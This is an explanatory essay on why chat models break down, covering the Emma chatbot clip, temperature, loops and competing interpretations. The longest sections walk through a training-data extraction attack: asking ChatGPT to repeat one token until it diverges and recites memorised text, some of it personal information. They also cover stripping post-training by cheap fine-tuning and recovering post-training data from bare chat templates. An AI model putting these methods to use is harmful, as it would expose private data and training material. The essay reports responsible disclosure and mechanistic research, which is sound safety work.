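# What a language model's breakdowns reveal about its dispositions

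## How a chat model produces text, and how that breaks down

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece of text at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. They usually write fluent prose, but some inputs and sampling settings far from ordinary use tend to make the output break down. The model may repeat a phrase endlessly, produce gibberish, recite its training text or write as if it were someone else. A condition that tends to cause such a breakdown is a *degenerate regime*. People disagree about what, if anything, these breakdowns reveal about how a model normally behaves.

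Emma is a video chatbot with a lifelike face, which the Seattle company Nuance Labs launched on 9 November 2026. According to Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), it runs on a "full-duplex" audiovisual model (it listens and speaks at the same time) and has a "deliberately crafted personality". Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, identifies the actress who provided the face and voice as Courtney Goffney. In a much-shared 80-second clip on X from late November, a woman asks Emma to say the letter A 100 times. According to Ameesha S (2026), in *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter*, Emma seemed reluctant, complied when the woman insisted, and then went from the letter to unintelligible words in an increasingly odd voice, ending in something like a laugh. LADbible's *AI chatbot that looks just like a real woman has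 meltdown* (2026) puts the change after only a few A's. Both that article and IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (2026) report screams as well as laughter.

The cause is unconfirmed. LADbible notes that Nuance Labs warned at launch that Emma makes mistakes when counting letters in words and cannot sing. Either weakness might be relevant, since saying a hundred A's requires counting and A's in quick succession resemble a held note, but this is a guess. The medium probably matters too. Nuance Labs built Emma to voice strong emotion, so laughs and cries may well be among the sounds it normally makes, whereas a text model's errors could only appear as words.

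Such episodes have four competing interpretations. The first is that breakdown strips away the trained assistant and exposes the model underneath. The best-known evidence for this is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which ChatGPT repeated a word several hundred times and then wrote mostly nonsense, with a small share copied from its training data. The second is that breakdown is a malfunction and isn't evidence of the model's tendencies. The main paper behind this view is *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). The third is that the model has slipped out of its usual character into a different one, an idea that draws on work on the "Assistant Axis", an internal pattern that tracks how assistant-like a model is being. The fourth is that breakdowns show habits particular to each model. *What LLMs Think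 When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) accordingly treats broken text as a "behavioral signal" to study, while earlier work often threw it away.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model predicts text in pieces called *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \ldots, x_t$, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The tokens the model takes in at a given step are its *context*, and the largest number it can take in at once is its *context window*.

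A mistake therefore stays in the context and affects every later prediction. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on machine learning, notes that the preceding tokens during training are always real text from the dataset, whereas during generation they are the model's own earlier choices. One weak choice can lead to a kind of context that rarely appeared in training. The basic loop has no step that checks for repeated text.

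A *base model* is a model that has learned only to predict the next token of text. It has no default personality and will continue whatever text it gets. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of similar questions are common in its training text. To get an answer instead, researchers put the label "User" before the question and the label "Assistant" at the end of the text, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. After answering, the base model also writes the user's next question.

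*Post-training* turns this trick into a product. Understanding AI describes how OpenAI did this in early 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company first trained a base model on example chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses, and used the rankings as a reward signal in further training. This process teaches the model the *Assistant persona*, the helpful character it plays by default. That character had little detail in the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI and its rivals have since given it traits, opinions and a name.

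Modern chatbots still use these labels in the form of a *chat template*, a set of hidden markers that show which text is the user's and which is the model's. A conversation is still one long document, and the model continues it from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Raschka notes that the model may write both sides of the conversation indefinitely if that marker is missing or the software fails to recognise the token that ends a turn. The assistant therefore depends partly on what post-training did to the model and partly on cues in the context. This is part of the appeal of the idea that there is something under the assistant, since one might hope to see it by removing the cues.

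### Temperature

The scores do not settle by themselves how adventurous the output will be. Before the software turns them into probabilities it divides them by a number $T$, the *temperature*. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

that is, $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. The limits, which *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) spells out, are easy to see. As $T$ approaches 0, the token with the highest score takes all the probability, and choosing it every time is known as *greedy decoding*. As $T$ grows without bound, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

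Between those limits the change can be abrupt. Suppose only one next token is sensible at some point in a sentence, and it scores 15 higher than each of 100,000 others. The sensible token then has weight $\exp(15/T)$, and the others have weight 1 each.

| Temperature | Weight of the sensible token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10 trillion | over 99.9999% |
| 1 | about 3.3 million | 97% |
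| 1.3 | about 103,000 | 51% |
| 1.5 | about 22,000 | 18% |
| 2 | about 1,800 | 1.8% |

The model and its ranking of the tokens are the same in every row. At $T = 2$ the sensible token is still about 1,800 times as likely as any other single token, but there are so many others that together they are more likely. The errors also accumulate. Even at $T = 1$, the chance of getting through 100 such steps without a stray token is only about 5%. Once a few stray tokens are in the context, the model is continuing a damaged text, and there is no reason to expect it to keep scoring the sensible token 15 points ahead.

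Real models can tolerate higher temperatures than the one in the worked example, because their unlikely tokens do not all have the same score and often several continuations would do. OpenAI lets users set the temperature between 0 and 2, and two studies ran into trouble above 1.8. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) stopped at 1.8 because higher values gave too many degenerate responses. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), where a model made simulated purchases of Pampers nappies, the answers became "erratic and nonsensical" above that temperature. In the worked example, a temperature of 1.8 would have reduced the sensible token's probability to 4%.

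### Loops and gibberish before chatbots

Researchers knew about both kinds of failure well before ChatGPT. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) is the classic account. It describes how GPT-2, an OpenAI base model, continued the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. *Beam search*, which keeps many partial continuations (here 32) and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, produced a respectable sentence about a study at a Mexican university and then repeated the university's name over and over. Pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's unaltered probabilities, produced a report on cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that was locally grammatical but almost unrelated to the opening.

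The most probable text is surprisingly bad. Holtzman and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to human writing and to its own, and found that human writing regularly includes less likely words, while beam-search output stays uniformly probable. They also found a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase leads the model to assign a higher probability to the next. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases sampled at random, so the effect seems to depend little on what a phrase means. They attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together get more probability than they should. The 100,000 alternatives in the example above are a crude version of that tail.

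Their remedy was *nucleus sampling*, or top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, say 90%, and draws from those. In the worked example at $T = 1$, that set contains just the sensible token, which solves the problem. At $T = 2$, if the software applies the temperature first, it takes about 90,000 tokens to reach the threshold, so the cutoff hardly helps.

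The same model with the same opening could produce a loop, gibberish or decent prose, depending on how the software drew the tokens. But *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the model's probabilities are themselves poor, because training for likelihood puts too much weight on repeats and common words. Penalising such tokens during training gave less repetitive text, even under greedy decoding and beam search.

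More recent evidence favours Welleck and colleagues, at least for loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report that looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but returned with *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They ran open reasoning models on high-school mathematics contest problems and counted a response as looping if a sequence of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 76% of responses, and its 32-billion-parameter relative in 37%. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while the larger "teacher" model whose outputs it had learned from looped in 4%. The small model could not loop so much more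 than its teacher if it had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly.

Pipis and colleagues used a toy task, finding a path through a graph, to show one way that imperfect learning leads to loops. In the training examples, the correct step forward has probability 0.7 and a return to the start has 0.3. If there are five branches and the model cannot learn which one is correct, the best it can do is spread the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the return every time, because it still has 0.3, even though the training data favoured progress by more than two to one. Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop but does not teach it which branch is correct.

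### Five degenerate regimes

In *long repetition*, which is Emma's case, a user asks for the same letter or word many times over. A text model typically complies for a while, then stops repeating and writes something else. The point where it switches is called *divergence*. The text that follows is mostly nonsense, sometimes with fragments of training text. The opposite failure is a *repetition loop*, in which the model cannot stop repeating itself. In the autumn of 2026, owners of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa reported that it had got stuck on "la" for minutes at a time (McNeal, 2026, *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*).

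Text breaks down at extreme temperatures. Near zero, the model may get stuck repeating itself. At high temperatures, it produces a wrong word, then continues the sentence to fit that word, and soon it no longer produces coherent sentences.

When input is *missing or dangling*, the model has nothing definite to respond to, because the chat template or the question is absent or the text breaks off halfway. Raschka observes that a prompt ending in an unfinished list may draw out more and more items of the same shape. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* collected output from models running without a chat template and found degenerate text in 6.8% of it, often long repeated phrases averaging 186 characters. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's. The paper concludes that such text is a systematic part of a model's behaviour rather than a random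 decoding error. The difference between families does suggest something stable, but rates alone cannot show whether it is a habit or a fault, since two makes of car can also have stable and different rates of engine failure.

An *overfull context* is one that approaches or exceeds what the model can handle. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models answering questions about long documents hit the output limit. It treated this as a sign of an endless loop, though an answer that was merely very long would also count. With 32,000 tokens of context, the rate was at or near zero for most models, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, reached 3.23% at temperature 0. The rate was higher with longer contexts, again mostly at low temperature. When the text exceeds the context window, the software has to cut something. If it cuts the opening instructions,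 the model may still write fluently but no longer do what its operator asked, which is harder to notice than a loop.

In *conversation with a copy*, two instances of one model talk to each other, each receiving the other's output as the user's words. Each message may make sense on its own, but the conversation loses its subject and settles into a pattern. If a model's long conversations tend to end in the same pattern wherever they started, that pattern is an *attractor state*. Understanding AI describes a related effect in chats with people, *persona drift*, in which something the model wrote out of character becomes part of the context and makes more of the same likely. A human user may change the subject, but a copy is less likely to because it has the same leanings as its partner.

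These conditions can overlap. For instance, a long repetition also fills the context, and a model's conversation with a copy of itself can end in a loop.

### Dispositions, and three questions to keep apart

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. A language model's disposition has the form "in condition C, the model does B with probability p." The statement "Emma makes scream-like sounds in most sessions in which a user insists on 100 A's" describes a disposition, but "Emma screams" does not because it leaves out the condition.

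In this sense, a model trivially has dispositions in degenerate regimes. The disagreement is about three further issues that are easy to confuse.

Finding out what the model does in the regime, and how often, takes many samples. The press accounts of Emma describe one clip, which shows that the sounds are possible but not how often they occur.

A breakdown may come from the way the software selects tokens, gaps in what the model learned, a missing marker in the template, or a character that the context has led the model to adopt. Similar output can have different causes. For example, a loop may come from greedy decoding or from a programming error that feeds the model its own response twice, which is why Raschka's advice on debugging loops begins with checking the code and the template.

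A breakdown with a dull cause can still help predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Pipis and colleagues found that looping at temperature 0 came from errors in learning. At higher temperatures the loops almost disappeared, but the same small models still wrote much longer solutions than their teacher, so the looping was a sign of a weakness that remained. An eerie laugh, however, may predict nothing about the next ordinary conversation. People who hold that breakdown exposes the model under the assistant are making a claim about what causes the breakdown. They usually expect a prediction about ordinary behaviour to follow, but the claim and the prediction need separate evidence.

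## The view that breakdown exposes the model under the assistant

The argument for this view starts from how little data post-training uses compared with the training before it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes for OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. The model first learned to predict text from 22.4 terabytes of data. Its post-training began with example conversations totalling about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 5 gigabytes at four bytes a token, so the first dataset was several thousand times larger.

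On this view, post-training is a thin layer. It adjusts a text predictor for situations like those in the example conversations, and a page filled with one repeated word is unlike any of them. In that situation the adjustment has nothing to work on, and the model returns to the task it practised for far longer, which is continuing text. The bluntest statement of this is in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post by the researchers who ran the best-known experiment. They write that their attack frees ChatGPT from its later training and makes it "fall back on its pre-training data". (*Pre-training* is the first and much longer stage, which produces the base model.)

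### The ChatGPT experiment

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their co-workers, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the experiment in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They aimed to measure how much training text an outsider could get a model to recite. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched existing text exactly. To choose that length, they compared training datasets with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

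OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the team built a substitute. They merged four large public datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a 9-terabyte corpus and indexed it for fast search. The method misses any training text outside the corpus, so the resulting rates are lower bounds. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online but only 70 in the corpus.

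They began with an attack from earlier work that gives a model a five-token snippet of Wikipedia to continue. Across nine open models whose training data is public, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens produced this way came from memorised passages. ChatGPT's chat template does not let users give the model text to continue, so the team asked it to repeat the snippet and then continue it. They collected 50 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT they studied, and only 0.02% came from memorised passages. The rate was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that follows instructions but has no training in conversation. Either ChatGPT had memorised much less than its sibling, or post-training was hiding what it had memorised.

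The repetition attack pointed to the second explanation. The team asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely and searched what it wrote after it diverged. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages. Nasr, Rando and colleagues later put the number at 27,171 for the same cost in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025). The passages included complete poems, computer code, the abstract of a paper in *Nature* and a website's terms of service over 4,000 characters long. About 3% of ChatGPT's tokens were copied, about 150 times the rate with the Wikipedia snippets.

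The team labelled 15,000 generations for personal information such as names, birthdays, addresses and phone numbers, and checked whether the information appeared in the corpus. They report that 16.9% of the generations they tested contained memorised personal information. In the later paper, an automatic search for only phone numbers and email addresses found them in 9.5% of 15,309 generations.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and published three months later. They say this particular attack no longer works. Other people had noticed the same odd behaviour in early August 2023 but did not realise that ChatGPT was reciting its training data.

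### Why only some words worked

The most effective words to repeat produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective, and every word that worked was a single token. When the team asked for a word made of several tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it or replied that doing so would not be productive. The team could measure the effect more closely in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI disclosed that model's token probabilities. After about 250 repetitions of a single token, the probability of one more fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%, but for words of two or three tokens it was still above 99% after several thousand.

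This is awkward for the thin-layer account. If the assistant fails because a page of one repeated word is unlike anything in post-training, a two-token word should cause the failure as reliably as a one-token word. The finding suggests that the divergence starts with how the network processes identical tokens, and researchers studying attention sinks have since looked for the cause there. The unfamiliarity of the input is therefore not enough to explain the breakdown, though the thin-layer account could still be right, because a mechanical fault could be what removes the assistant layer.

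The single-token rule also had exceptions. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) recounts that in January 2024, engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox told OpenAI about a related weakness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI confirmed and patched. By then OpenAI was filtering out requests that repeated a single token. According to notes accompanying Dropbox's code, some repeated phrases of several tokens still caused divergence and could bring out memorised text. So the number of tokens in the repeated phrase probably affects how easily a model diverges, but a single token is not strictly required.

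### Stored text is not a restored model

One part of the view is well supported, namely that post-training made ChatGPT much less likely to recite memorised passages but did not erase them. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had recited and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while the instruct sibling completed 75%. The two models probably had different post-training, so the passages that both had memorised almost certainly came from pre-training.

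Nasr and colleagues also tried to remove the assistant deliberately. For about $3, they used OpenAI's public service for customising models to train GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 documents, so that it would continue whatever text it received. The share of its output that was copied, measured with Wikipedia snippets, rose from 0.08% to 4.3%. When the 1,000 documents were passages that ChatGPT had recited earlier, the share rose to 16.9%. The same method worked on GPT-4, where the repetition attack had failed.

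Undoing so much with $3 of training suggests that the layer is thin and shows that someone can remove it. It doesn't show that breakdown removes it, because the training changes the model's internal numbers and a long repetition does not. The deliberate removal was also incomplete in the one case where the researchers could compare a model with its base version. Meta's Llama 2 70B copied 4.1% of its tokens as a base model and none as a chat model. After extra training with ordinary documents, the chat model copied 0.12%, and after extra training with recited passages, it copied 1.4%.

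The evidence that the attack restores the base model, which might be called the *reversion* claim, is much weaker than the evidence that it releases stored text. About 3% of ChatGPT's tokens during the attack matched the corpus, or just over 5% in the most productive configuration that *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* mentions. The hand search suggests that the true figure might be twice that. A base model also writes mostly new text, so the low share alone doesn't count against the reversion claim. But *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes the rest of the output as often nonsensical, whereas a base model that continues an ordinary web page usually produces text that reads like a web page.

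A defender can reply that a page of one repeated word is a strange input for a base model too, and that a base model might also respond with nonsense. Tests on open models confirm this. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 repetition prompts to the base version of Llama 2 70B, and it diverged in 78% of cases. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models, including the base models Pythia and LLaMA, and all of them diverged to some extent. The reply explains the nonsense, but it also weakens the defender's evidence. Base models diverge even though they have no assistant layer to lose, so divergence in a chatbot is not by itself a sign that such a layer has come off.

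The copying rates do not look like a return to normal base-model behaviour either. ChatGPT's base model is not public, but its instruct sibling is the closest available substitute, and ChatGPT copied about three times as often during the attack as the sibling did when prompted with Wikipedia snippets. The open base models copied less in the repetition test than they did with snippets. LLaMA 65B copied 0.79% of its tokens when it continued snippets, but recited memorised text in fewer than 0.14% of cases in the repetition test. These comparisons are rough because the prompts differ, but they suggest that a diverging model is in an unusual state whether or not it has ever been an assistant.

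Ko and colleagues found a sign of what that condition is. They measured the model's uncertainty at each step by its *entropy*,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_{t,v} \log_2 p_{t,v},$$

where $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next token, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 16.6 bits when 100,000 are. They sorted the responses into continued repetition, meaningless text and memorised text. In the memorised cases, a run of very uncertain predictions came just before the recitation, while the other two kinds of response usually lacked such a long, high spike. In one example, the model went from repeating a symbol to reciting Psalm 23. The spike did not guarantee a recitation, but recitation did not seem to happen without it.

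One possible explanation is that an uncertain model writes nearly random tokens until a few happen to match the opening of a text it has memorized, after which each next word is easy to predict. That would fit the earlier finding that models more readily recite passages repeated many times in their training data. This is a guess, but if it is right, the recited passages appear where nearly random output happened to become orderly again, and we can learn little from them about what the model would write from a normal start.

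### Google's later tests

Google has run a version of the test on several generations of its Gemini models, with 3,750 prompts spread evenly over 125 single-token characters. Nasr and colleagues report the first test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of runs. About 0.35% of the diverged tokens were memorised, and these memorised tokens came from only 23 documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the next two generations, gives divergence rates of roughly 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite and 59% for the Gemini 2.5 family. About 0.2% of the resulting text was memorised, often boilerplate code or web content. When the models did not diverge, it was often because they refused the request or seemed confused by it.

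Divergence was thus still common in 2025, two years after the ChatGPT experiment, even though the amount of recited text was small. The low figure is weak evidence against reversion, because a model that has memorised little would recite little even if it reverted completely. Google also tested memorisation directly, by giving its models the first 50 tokens of passages from over 700,000 training documents, and the Gemini 2 models produced the next 50 much less often than Google's earlier models. The share of memorised text is therefore a poor measure of reversion, and so is the high figure for ChatGPT, on which the view largely rests.

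Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers content safety, attempts to provoke misbehaviour and dangerous capabilities. It reports neither a divergence test nor a memorisation rate, so it does not show whether the 59% figure has gone up or down.

### Post-training data comes out too

If breakdown removes the assistant, the output should resemble pre-training data. Barbero and colleagues found a condition in which much of it resembles post-training data instead. They gave open models only the opening of the chat template, stopping where the user's message would start, and let them continue at temperature 1. With that message missing, the models made up a user's question and often answered it.

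The researchers generated a million such texts with OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of its post-training. Because exact matching would have found few copies, they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and scored each pair by how closely the two lists aligned. In one case the model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and working as a training example, but with different wrong options. The pair scored 0.986 out of 1 on embeddings but only 0.70 on a standard measure of spelling similarity, where the usual threshold for a near-copy is 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching would have undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold.

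A model that has learned to write arithmetic problems will sometimes write one close to an example it has seen, so high similarity alone does not show recitation. The model Open-Reasoner-Zero provides more direct evidence. It learned to reason through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct answers and does not directly teach the model to reproduce the questions. Given only the start of its template, it still produced some of its training questions word for word. For some questions, the probability it assigned to the exact wording rose from about $10^{-11}$ before this training to $10^{-5}$ after it.

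The extracted data was also good enough to train an assistant. The researchers filtered the generated examples and trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. On most of eight standard tests, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on the original data. It scored higher on grade-school arithmetic (78% against 74%) but clearly lower on following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

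This result is hard to reconcile with the thin-layer picture. Without the user's question, the model had no task, and it produced the material that had taught it to be an assistant. A defender can fairly answer that the template cued this output, since its markers appear only in post-training. To check how much the cue mattered, the researchers also started OLMo 2 13B from the single token that marks the beginning of a document. The average similarity to the closest post-training example fell only from 0.892 to 0.857. That seems a small drop, but it is hard to interpret without the base model's score from the same start, since unrelated texts can also have fairly high embedding scores.

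Taken with the ChatGPT experiment, these results suggest that what a model writes when it breaks down depends on the last cues in the context. A repeated word led to fragments of web pages, and an empty user turn led to exercises. It is not obvious why either should count as the model under the assistant. The base model and the assistant are also becoming harder to separate. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction-like and reasoning data in the earlier stages of training. The base version of a recent model may therefore already write somewhat like an assistant, and a chatbot that reverted to it might not sound very different.

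### What would confirm reversion

The reversion claim makes a prediction that researchers could test on any open model with a published base version. After a breakdown, the chat model's output should match the output of its own base version in distribution, meaning that the same kinds of text should appear in the same proportions. One way to check is to compare the two models' probabilities at each step. For a context $c$, the gap between them is

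$$D(c) = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid c)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid c)}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid c)}.$$

$D(c)$ is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. If a long repetition exposes the model under the assistant, $D(c)$ should be large in ordinary conversation and drop close to 0 when the model diverges.

A low value would need two checks before it counted as confirmation. First, the gap after divergence would have to be smaller than the gap on similar web text, because both versions of a model may make similar predictions about an ordinary web page without any breakdown. Second, the comparison would have to rule out cases where both models are almost completely uncertain, because their predictions will be similar if each spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. That similarity would reflect a shared malfunction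 rather than one model turning into the other.

A second test would give both versions the same long run of repeated words and compare the texts they produce. A program would then guess which version wrote each text. If its guesses were no better than chance, that would strongly support the reversion claim. If the chat model's text still contained apologies, offers of help or made-up user questions more often than the base model's, some of the assistant's behavior would have persisted through the breakdown. None of the studies above made this comparison, and outsiders cannot make it for ChatGPT because OpenAI has not released the base model.

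Even if a breakdown did return the assistant to its base model, that would also not show how the assistant behaves in normal use. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* concedes that it would be unsurprising for a base model to produce hate speech, since it has learned from the whole internet, and that this might reveal little about the finished product. In the paper's tests, ChatGPT copied less training text than any other model when prompted with Wikipedia snippets, but under the repetition attack it copied more than any of the others had with the snippets. The breakdown was good evidence of what ChatGPT had stored, but a poor guide to how often it would recite training text in response to the snippets, because the rate under the attack was about 150 times higher.

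## The view that breakdown is only a malfunction

The sudden change in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after about 250 repetitions of a token could simply be a fault. On the malfunction view, every breakdown is a fault with a local cause in the network, in the way the software picks tokens or in the computers that run it, and that cause is unrelated to the model's values or character. If this is right, someone who has found the cause should be able to produce the same breakdown with a different input that sets off the same fault, and to remove the breakdown without changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

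### How the first token becomes an attention sink

Itay Yona and four co-workers at Google DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley came closest to doing both, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Like nearly all current language models, it is a *transformer*, a stack of layers that each update a list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal state. Each layer first applies *attention*, which adds to a token's state a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. A bank of *neurons* then adds further values depending on patterns in the state.

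Attention weights always add up to 1, so a model has to put attention somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. Trained models put much of it on the first token, whatever that token is, and this token contributes little to the average. A token that absorbs attention this way is called an *attention sink*. Earlier research linked sinks to fluent writing, so they are probably useful to the model.

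For this to work, the network has to identify the first token, but Llama 2 has no direct signal of a token's absolute position. Its first attention layer finds the first token indirectly. The units in that layer give little weight to copies of the current token and much more to any different token. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, and this leaves a distinctive mark on its state. Yona and his co-workers found a single neuron whose response perfectly separated first tokens from all others. In a slightly later layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large values to the state, which then attracts attention in the layers above.

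### Why a long repetition looks like a first token

This method fails on a long run of one token. Almost every token before the current one is a copy of it, so the first layer has hardly any different tokens to attend to and marks the repeats as it would mark a first token. The sink neurons then enlarge the repeats' states and turn them into sinks, so the text has hundreds of sinks instead of one.

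Yona and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the network confuses the two cases. In simplified form, attention changes the state $v$ of the last token to

$$z = v + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where the $v_j$ are the states of all the tokens so far, including the last, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. If the text is a single token, the sum is just $v$ and the result is $2v$. If the text is a thousand copies of that token, the sum is still $v$, because an average of identical things is the same whatever the weights. The usual methods of encoding position don't help, since they change the weights and leave the things being averaged alone.

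A real prompt has other tokens before the run, such as the instruction to repeat. The difference between the two results is then at most $2rA$, where $r$ is the length of the longest state vector and $A$ is the total attention on those earlier tokens. The number of earlier tokens stays fixed as the run grows, so $A$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of repeats. If attention were spread evenly, a ten-token instruction would receive 17% of it after 50 repeats, 2% after 500 and 0.2% after 5,000. Each later layer can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so the difference also shrinks toward zero for the network as a whole.

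According to the theorem, as the number of repeats grows, the internal state of the last repeat approaches the state of the same token standing alone. Because the model's prediction depends on that state, in the limit the model predicts as if that token were its entire input, and the instruction to repeat it has no effect.

A limit doesn't give the number of repetitions needed in practice, so the researchers measured it. Sinks appeared after about 450 repeats in the original LLaMA, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Emma broke down before saying a hundred A's. That would be far too early for a text model of this kind, but a speech model may use many tokens for one spoken letter, so the early breakdown doesn't rule out this mechanism.

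The same reasoning fits the finding that ChatGPT diverged only on single-token words. When the repeated word has two tokens, each can always attend to the other, so the first layer shouldn't mark either as a first token. The average also contains two different states, so it doesn't approach that of a lone token. This supports the malfunction view, because the thin-layer account didn't explain why the number of tokens should matter.

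### Causing and removing the fault

To check that the sink neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero, which is called *ablation*. The unusually large states shrank for both the first token and the repeats. They found similar neurons and similar effects of ablation in LLaMA, Llama 3 and Mistral.

The researchers then produced attention sinks without exact repetition. In Llama 2, the first attention layer handles different groups of tokens with different units, and a sequence of different tokens from one group can trigger the same fault. A filter that blocks repeated words would therefore miss the underlying weakness. This might also explain why some repeated phrases of several tokens still worked against OpenAI's models after the company began filtering, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect those models to check. The researchers did not measure how often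 their new inputs led to divergence or recited text.

Ablation would be a poor repair, since it also removes the useful sink at the first token. The paper's patch is more selective. While the model reads a prompt, the patch copies the sink neuron's value at the second token, where there should be no sink, to every later token, and leaves the first token's value unchanged. Patching three models changed their scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. The paper calls these changes negligible, which seems fair for the two LLaMA models, but Mistral's score fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

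The evidence that the patch stops divergence is weaker, consisting of examples of output before and after, with no rate over many prompts. The account of which inputs trigger the mechanism is also incomplete. Of six words that the researchers repeated 1,200 times in Llama 2, three never became sinks, and the way the first layer detects a first token was specific to that model. So the mechanism is well established as one cause of divergence in some open models and is a plausible guess for ChatGPT.

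### Loops as errors in learning

Attention sinks may explain why a model stops repeating when it should continue, but reasoning models often have the opposite problem and get stuck in loops. Pipis and colleagues attribute these loops to errors in learning, because a small model looped far more than its teacher model.

Their path-finding example, in which the correct branch loses to an easy return, is a case of a general proposition. Suppose that at some point in a solution the training examples take an easy, repetitive step with probability $p$, such as restating a known fact. Otherwise they take the step that makes progress, but the model cannot tell that step apart from $n-1$ wrong ones. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to whatever the examples did, so it chooses its probabilities $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ for the others to maximise

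$$p \log q_0 + \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i.$$

The best solution is $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$, so the easy step keeps all its probability while the correct step's is split among $n$ branches. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. In the path-finding example, $p$ is 0.3 and the threshold is about 2.3, so three branches would cause a loop, just as five would.

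As the temperature rises, the model becomes more likely to leave the loop. Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. If the easy step has five alternatives, all equally likely, the chance of taking the easy step again is 90% at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

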